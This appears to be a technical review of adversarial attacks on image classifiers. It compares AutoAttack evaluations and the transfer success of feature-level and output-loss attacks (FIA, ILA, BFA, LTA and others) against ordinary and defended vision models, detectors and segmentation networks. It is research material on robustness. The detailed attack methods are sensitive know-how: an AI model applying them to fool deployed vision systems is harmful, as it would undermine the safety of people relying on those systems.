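Most current evaluations use AutoAttack. It is the standard test of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with results for more than 120 models, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

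- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD towards chosen wrong classes, using a ratio of differences between logits that does not change when all logits grow together.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses into a chosen wrong class.
- Square, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

All four attacks use the class scores, and none includes a feature loss. An image counts as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. The attacks can differ greatly in strength on the same network. For one defended face classifier in that paper, accuracy was 88.8 per cent under Square and 0.9 per cent under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

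On ImageNet the usual budget is ε = 4. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without robust training to less than 10 per cent accuracy. That left hardly any difference between them to measure, so the paper used FGSM and PGD for its main comparison. The robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* (2026) keep between 26 and 64 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, and between 50 and 84 per cent on clean images.

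Plain PGD overstates the robustness of such models even with 100 steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that, on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, eleven RobustBench models are between 2.3 and 6.0 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD. A robust WideResNet is more accurate than a small transformer, XCiT-S12, under PGD (48.4 versus 46.0 per cent) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4 versus 43.1 per cent).

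A feature attack could therefore beat PGD on a robust ImageNet model without fooling it on any image that AutoAttack misses. FDA and FIA were tested on older networks and compared mostly with PGD, MI-FGSM and similar attacks, so it isn't known whether they would find such images. RobustBench accepts outside evaluations with attacks adapted to a particular defence, and these could use a feature loss. To lower a model's listed accuracy, the attack would have to fool the model on at least one image where all four parts of AutoAttack fail.

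## How does it compare on models the attacker cannot see?

Most feature losses transfer better than plain I-FGSM. Losses that treat all features alike transfer better than I-FGSM with momentum (MI-FGSM) from some source networks and worse from others, while losses that weight features by importance outperform MI-FGSM more often. Output-loss attacks have also improved since 2021, and the best of them now transfer at least as well as the best feature attacks.

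### Four source networks under equal settings

Wang and colleagues tested FIA and the other attacks on the same 1,000 images, with the same budget (ε = 16) and the same ten steps of 1.6. Their output-loss baseline, MI-FGSM, uses the same momentum update as FIA, so FIA's lead comes from its loss and the 30 masked copies used to compute its weights. A comparison with plain I-FGSM would make every feature loss look better.

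When perturbations made on Inception-v3 were tested on Inception-v4, MI-FGSM succeeded on 41.6 per cent of images, NRDM on 68.1, FDA on 71.9 and FIA on 83.5. When they were made on VGG-16 and tested on Inception-v3, the rates were 80.3 per cent for MI-FGSM, 73.6 for NRDM, 76.1 for FDA and 95.7 for FIA. The two unweighted feature losses, NRDM and FDA, thus had higher success rates than MI-FGSM's output loss when the source was Inception-v3, but lower rates when it was VGG-16.

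The next table gives the average success rate on the six ordinary networks other than the source. PIDIM is an output-loss attack that combines DIM's random resizing with PI-FGSM's patch-wise steps.

| Source | MI-FGSM | PIDIM | NRDM | FDA | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 36.7% | 61.5% | 52.2% | 54.8% | 74.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.6% | 65.1% | 52.7% | 52.8% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 64.6% | 85.6% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 87.3% |
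| VGG-16 | 84.4% | 91.1% | 74.2% | 78.8% | 96.0% |

NRDM and FDA each beat MI-FGSM in 17 of the 24 transfers. Both lose in the same seven, which are all six transfers from VGG-16 and the one from ResNet-152 to its close relative ResNet-50.

Feature losses may help mainly by reducing overfitting to the source model, which would leave them little to improve when the source is VGG-16. Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller networks make better sources because an attack on a large network is more likely to settle in a poor local optimum. That would explain why the advantage disappears with VGG-16, but not why NRDM and FDA fall 10 and 6 points behind. Part of that gap probably arises because both are already weaker than MI-FGSM on the source itself. FDA is also limited to a single layer here.

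FIA beats PIDIM in 23 of the 24 transfers. Its average lead is 6.9 percentage points, but only 1.7 when ResNet-152 is the source model. The overall lead is a relative improvement of about 9 per cent, close to the 9.5 per cent that Wang and colleagues report. They also combined FIA's feature loss with the techniques PIDIM uses to improve output-loss attacks, which raised FIA's average from 82.8 to 87.9 per cent.

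### Adversarially trained targets

Wang and colleagues ran a second test on five adversarially trained Inception networks. Three of them were trained on attacks made on several other networks, which makes them harder targets for transfer. TI-DIM, a rival attack that uses the output loss, smooths the gradient. Adding patch-wise steps raises its average over all sources and targets only from 49.3 to 49.7 per cent. The table gives averages over the five targets, and its last column shows FIA combined with TI-DIM and patch-wise steps.

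| Source | MI-FGSM | TI-DIM | FIA | FIA combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 15.9% | 38.3% | 43.8% | 60.1% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 22.4% | 50.8% | 48.1% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 33.5% | 53.2% | 60.0% | 66.5% |
| VGG-16 | 59.8% | 55.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% |

FIA's success rate is at least 23 percentage points higher than MI-FGSM's from every source network, but it is lower than TI-DIM's in seven of 20 individual transfers. From Inception-v3 to Ens-IncRes-v2, for example, FIA succeeded on 23.5 per cent of images and TI-DIM on 30.4 per cent. All seven of these transfers were to the three networks trained on adversarial images made using several other networks.

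Smoothing may help because it replaces fine noise with broader patterns, which these networks have been trained less to resist. However, it weakens attacks generated from VGG-16, where TI-DIM does worse than MI-FGSM, and adding smoothing and the other techniques to FIA lowers its score by nine points. The best method against a defended network therefore depends on the source model as well as the target.

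For defended networks, FIA masked 10 per cent of pixels instead of 30, and the patch-wise attacks dropped momentum. Wang and colleagues left NRDM and FDA out of this test because they performed badly, so the good results apply to the weighted loss, not to feature losses in general.

With two ResNets and two VGG networks as joint sources, FIA had an average success rate of 86.6 per cent against the defended networks, compared with 66.8 per cent for MI-FGSM. Compared with using VGG-16 alone, the extra sources raised MI-FGSM's average by seven percentage points and FIA's by about three.

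### Letting I-FGSM choose the direction

An attacker can also use the two kinds of loss one after the other. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, take the result of an ordinary attack and enlarge its effect on one layer. Their Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) has three steps:

1. Run I-FGSM, or another attack, for ten steps.
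2. Record how the result changed the features at layer k. Call this change d.
3. Return to the clean image and take ten new signed steps that push the features as far as possible along d.

With c for the clean features and a for the current ones, the loss in the third step is

L = −Σᵢ dᵢ · (aᵢ − cᵢ),  ∂L/∂aᵢ = −dᵢ

In the four-channel example, suppose I-FGSM changes the features from (0, 2, 4, 6) to (1, 2, 3, 3), so d = (1, 0, −1, −3). The I-FGSM result has a loss of −11. The feature map (3, 3, 1, 4) changes the clean features in a noticeably different direction, but its loss is slightly lower, at −12, because the change is longer (4.8 against 3.3). ILA will therefore trade some of the original direction for a larger disturbance.

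Huang and colleagues argue that this exchange is impossible in pixel space, where a larger perturbation is also more visible. In a hidden layer, the disturbance can grow while the pixel changes stay within the same budget. The original direction still matters, because large random disturbances do little harm.

ILA's loss, like FIA's, is a weighted sum of features with fixed weights. FIA takes its weights from gradients, while ILA takes them from the change in features that I-FGSM produced. The gradient of ILA's loss is nonzero at the clean image, so the attack doesn't need random noise to start, unlike an attack that maximises plain feature distance.

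Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of an ordinary attack with ten steps of the same attack followed by ten of ILA, to keep the computation equal. With MI-FGSM as the ordinary attack, ILA lowered the target's accuracy by a further 3 to 10 points in all 12 transfers between four CIFAR-10 networks. On the source network, ILA was weaker in two cases and stronger in two.

They also found a way to choose the layer without testing on any target model. They run ILA on each layer in turn and measure how much it enlarges the disturbance at every layer of the source model. Some of the resulting curves peak at the layer under attack, and they pick the latest layer whose curve does this. In the MI-FGSM tests, this method picked the best layer for three of the four source models. For the fourth, GoogLeNet, the layer it picked was at most 1.3 points worse than the best one.

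A second version of the loss separates length from direction:

L = −λ · ‖a − c‖₂ / ‖d‖₂ − cos(a − c, d)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, and λ sets the weight given to length. This version transferred better with a well-chosen λ, but the best value differed between models. An attacker who cannot test on the target may therefore do better with the simpler loss.

### What the second stage adds on ImageNet

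*Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* supplies the direct comparison with plain I-FGSM that the FIA tests lack. It also modifies ILA. During the first attack it records the feature change hₜ − h₀ and the cross-entropy lₜ at every step, then looks for weights w that predict the loss from the features:

minimise over w:  Σₜ ( w · (hₜ − h₀) − lₜ )² + λ‖w‖²

The second stage pushes the features along w instead of d. If the sum includes only the last step of the first attack, the method becomes ILA. Including every step lets the attack use directions from the early steps of I-FGSM, before it overfitted to the source model.

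The source model was a ResNet-50, and the perturbation budget was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 7.7 colour levels. The table gives average success rates on ten other ImageNet networks.

| First attack | Alone | Followed by ILA | Followed by the regression version |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.3% | 56.5% | 60.4% |
| PGD | 29.0% | 57.6% | 60.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 34.9% | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 42.9% | 62.9% | 64.2% |

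ILA more than doubles I-FGSM's transfer rate, while success on the source model stays above 99.9 per cent. With a budget of about 25 levels, I-FGSM alone succeeds 55.3 per cent of the time on unseen models, and ILA raises this to 94.9 per cent. The regression version is only 0.2 points better than ILA at this budget, compared with four points at the smaller one.

MI-FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM on its own, but it is a worse starting point for ILA. An attack's own transfer rate is therefore a poor guide to how useful its direction is to ILA. TAP, which adds feature distance to the output loss from the start, beats MI-FGSM by eight points and still gains 20 more when ILA is applied as a second stage.

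These gains are less tightly controlled than Huang and colleagues' results, because the combined attacks ran a second stage of 100 steps after a first stage of ten and so used more computation than a ten-step attack. Extra I-FGSM steps often fail to improve transfer between classifiers, so the added computation alone probably doesn't explain a gain of 31 points.

### Detectors and segmentation networks

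Lu and colleagues designed Dispersion Reduction to transfer to tasks other than classification as well. They ran it and four output-loss attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, then tested the perturbed images on five object detectors and two segmentation networks.

The next table gives their results on COCO and VOC photographs, with α = 4 and T = 100 for every attack. Detection scores are mean average precision. Segmentation scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Both run from 0 to 100, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

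| Attack | Detection, average of 30 tests | Segmentation, average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 20.7 | 27.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 18.5 | 26.2 |
| DIM | 16.6 | 23.3 |
| TI-DIM | 14.7 | 23.9 |
| Dispersion Reduction | 12.8 | 20.0 |

(A few of the printed scores for MI-FGSM and DIM look like misprints that make these attacks seem slightly weaker than they were.)

Dispersion Reduction performs best on both detection and segmentation. It beats PGD in all 30 detection tests and MI-FGSM in 28. At equal settings, it leads the best output-loss attack by about 2 points for detection (TI-DIM) and 3.3 for segmentation (DIM). Lu and colleagues report leads of 3.9 and 5.9 points, but those figures match an average over each rival's weaker and stronger settings.

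All five detection tests in which Dispersion Reduction was not the best attack used YOLOv3. Of the five detectors tested, YOLOv3 is the only one built on DarkNet; three of the others use a ResNet-50 and one uses a MobileNet. The choice of detectors may therefore have influenced the average. On segmentation, Dispersion Reduction was the best attack, or within half a point of the best, in every test.

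Lu and colleagues also found an advantage on commercial vision services.

The comparison does not include another attack on middle-layer features, such as NRDM or FIA, so it does not show whether Dispersion Reduction wins because it makes activations uniform or because any disturbance at conv3.3 would work. None of the open models tested was an image classifier, so a good result on detectors is only indirect evidence about transfer to an unseen ImageNet network.

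### The same attacks in 2026

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses the same budget and steps as the FIA tests, with a ResNet-50 as the source. The next table gives separate averages for three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences as targets. The benchmark's feature attacks use momentum by default, so the MI-FGSM row is the right baseline for measuring the effect of the loss.

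| Attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| ILA | 55.6% | 25.1% | 29.4% |
| FIA | 59.1% | 24.7% | 31.8% |
| NAA | 52.8% | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| DANAA | 79.6% | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| RPA | 82.7% | 52.2% | 46.2% |
| P2FA | 93.2% | 69.5% | 48.8% |
| BFA | 90.4% | 73.5% | 52.3% |

Every feature attack in the table beats plain I-FGSM in all three groups, but much of the older attacks' lead comes from momentum. On convolutional networks, FIA beats I-FGSM by 30 points, while MI-FGSM beats it by 20. On transformers, FIA and ILA are only about two points better than MI-FGSM, and on the defences neither has a clear advantage over it.

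The newer attacks do far better, including on transformers, although their perturbations come from a convolutional network. BFA's success rate on transformers is more than three times MI-FGSM's. BFA and P2FA are so far ahead that the choice of loss must matter well beyond what momentum contributes, unless the extra gradients they compute explain the difference.

The average for the defences combines small and large differences between attacks. Against an adversarially trained network, the success rate is 40.6 per cent for MI-FGSM and 44.6 for BFA. Against randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, the rates are 27.4 and 33.0 per cent. Against HGD, which removes noise from the image before classification, the rate rises from 17.9 per cent for MI-FGSM to 78.0 for BFA.

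DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model, stops most feature attacks. BFA has a success rate of 26.0 per cent against it, and FIA has 12.1 per cent, slightly less than MI-FGSM at 13.3 per cent. The patch-wise PI-FGSM reaches 38.3 per cent, although BFA is much stronger on every ordinary target other than the source. As with TI-DIM in 2021, the attack with the coarser pattern does better against some defences.

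### Which of the original rankings hold?

FIA still beats MI-FGSM on other convolutional networks in the benchmark, but by less than in its own paper. Wang and colleagues measured a lead of 28 points in 2021 when transferring from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3. The lead on Inception-v3 is 2.8 points in the benchmark, which uses ResNet-50 as the source. MI-FGSM is ahead on the transformer ViT, with 14.5 per cent against FIA's 12.6. Unsuitable FIA settings in the benchmark may again explain part of the drop.

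*Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* reports better average transfer for its regression version of ILA than for the original, at every budget and with every first attack. In the benchmark, however, ILA beats the regression version by 68.7 to 63.6 per cent on VGG-16 and by 33.4 to 21.7 on Inception-v3, where both do worse than MI-FGSM. The benchmark's shorter runs may explain the reversal, since the original tests gave each second stage 100 steps. Newer ResNet weights could also matter, because Wang and colleagues note that recent releases were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than the old ones.

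TAP, a method from 2018, succeeds on more than 93 per cent of images against VGG-16, well above the later FIA and RPA. Progress since then has therefore been less steady than the papers suggest, with each reporting gains over the last.

The benchmark does not include NRDM, FDA or Dispersion Reduction, so the claims for these unweighted losses still depend on older comparisons. It also omits SAFER, by Luo and colleagues, whose reported gains over FIA come from its own paper.

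### Against the newest output-loss attacks

Output-loss attacks have also improved greatly since MI-FGSM. MEF searches for a perturbation whose neighbours also have a high loss, because such flat regions are more likely to exist in other networks. OPS optimises the perturbation over many transformations and random changes of the image. In the same benchmark, MEF averages 93.6 per cent on convolutional networks, 81.6 on transformers and 60.3 on defences, while OPS averages 98.7, 94.8 and 82.0. Both beat BFA in all three groups, and OPS beats it by 63 points on DiffPure.

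This does not mean the output loss itself is better. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks from different categories, because an attacker can combine them. They also note that many recent attacks improve transfer by computing gradients on several copies of the image, which takes more computation. Their benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step. A fairer test would compare a feature loss and an output loss using the same sampling procedure and equal computation.

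*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) introduces LTA, an attack that also uses the cross-entropy loss but changes a compact code for the photograph rather than the pixels. LTA produces this code with the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, adjusts it to raise the classifier's loss, then decodes the result into an image. Small changes to the code tend to produce smooth, broad changes in the picture.

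The comparison covers LTA and several recent attacks, each run from three source networks. P2FA, BFA and ILPD act on features, and ILPD mixes the features of the clean and attacked images. GI-FGSM and ANDA use an output loss. The averages cover nine networks, including the source.

| Attack | Source ResNet-50 | Source ResNet-152 | Source VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 52.2% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
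| ANDA | 74.1% | 79.9% | 68.7% |
| ILPD | 74.4% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| P2FA | 83.4% | 90.6% | 67.5% |
| BFA | 82.7% | 89.0% | 78.9% |
| LTA | 89.9% | 92.4% | 98.4% |

LTA transfers best from all three source models, and its largest gains are on transformers. With ResNet-50 as the source, it fools ViT on 71.3 per cent of images, compared with 49.5 per cent for BFA. However, the conditions are not equal, because LTA penalises changes above ε = 16 instead of clipping them, so some pixels may exceed the budget. LTA also takes 150 steps with four altered copies of the image at each step, which requires 600 classifier gradients, while ten-step MI-FGSM requires ten.

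The other rows are more useful for comparing losses. P2FA is the best of the five older attacks when the source model is either ResNet, but it falls behind BFA, ILPD and ANDA when the source is VGG-16. A ranking measured on one source model may not hold on another, as happened with NRDM and FDA in 2021. VGG-16 is not consistently the better source here, since GI-FGSM, P2FA and BFA all do better from ResNet-152.

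For BFA and P2FA from ResNet-50, Shaar and colleagues obtained rates within five points of the benchmark's on every ordinary target that both papers tested. This agreement makes a simple error in either paper less likely, but Shaar and colleagues used public implementations, so they may have run much of the same code.

### Producing a chosen label

Feature attacks are much less successful at making a model predict a chosen label than at making it predict any wrong label. In the benchmark's targeted tests, BFA makes VGG-16 choose the requested label for 4.2 per cent of images, compared with an untargeted success rate of 94.1 per cent on the same model. Its loss suppresses features that support the correct class, which gives the attacker little control over which class the model predicts instead.

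Attacks designed for targeted transfer do better, but the evidence does not clearly favour features. Wang and colleagues conclude that changing intermediate features consistently beats changing the final scores, but their results are mixed. On VGG-16, CFM, which mixes in features from clean images, reaches 54.2 per cent, raising the target class's logit reaches 22.8, and FFT, which fine-tunes the image in feature space, reaches 11.5. Raising the logit also beats FFT on Inception-v3, by 19.4 per cent to 6.3.
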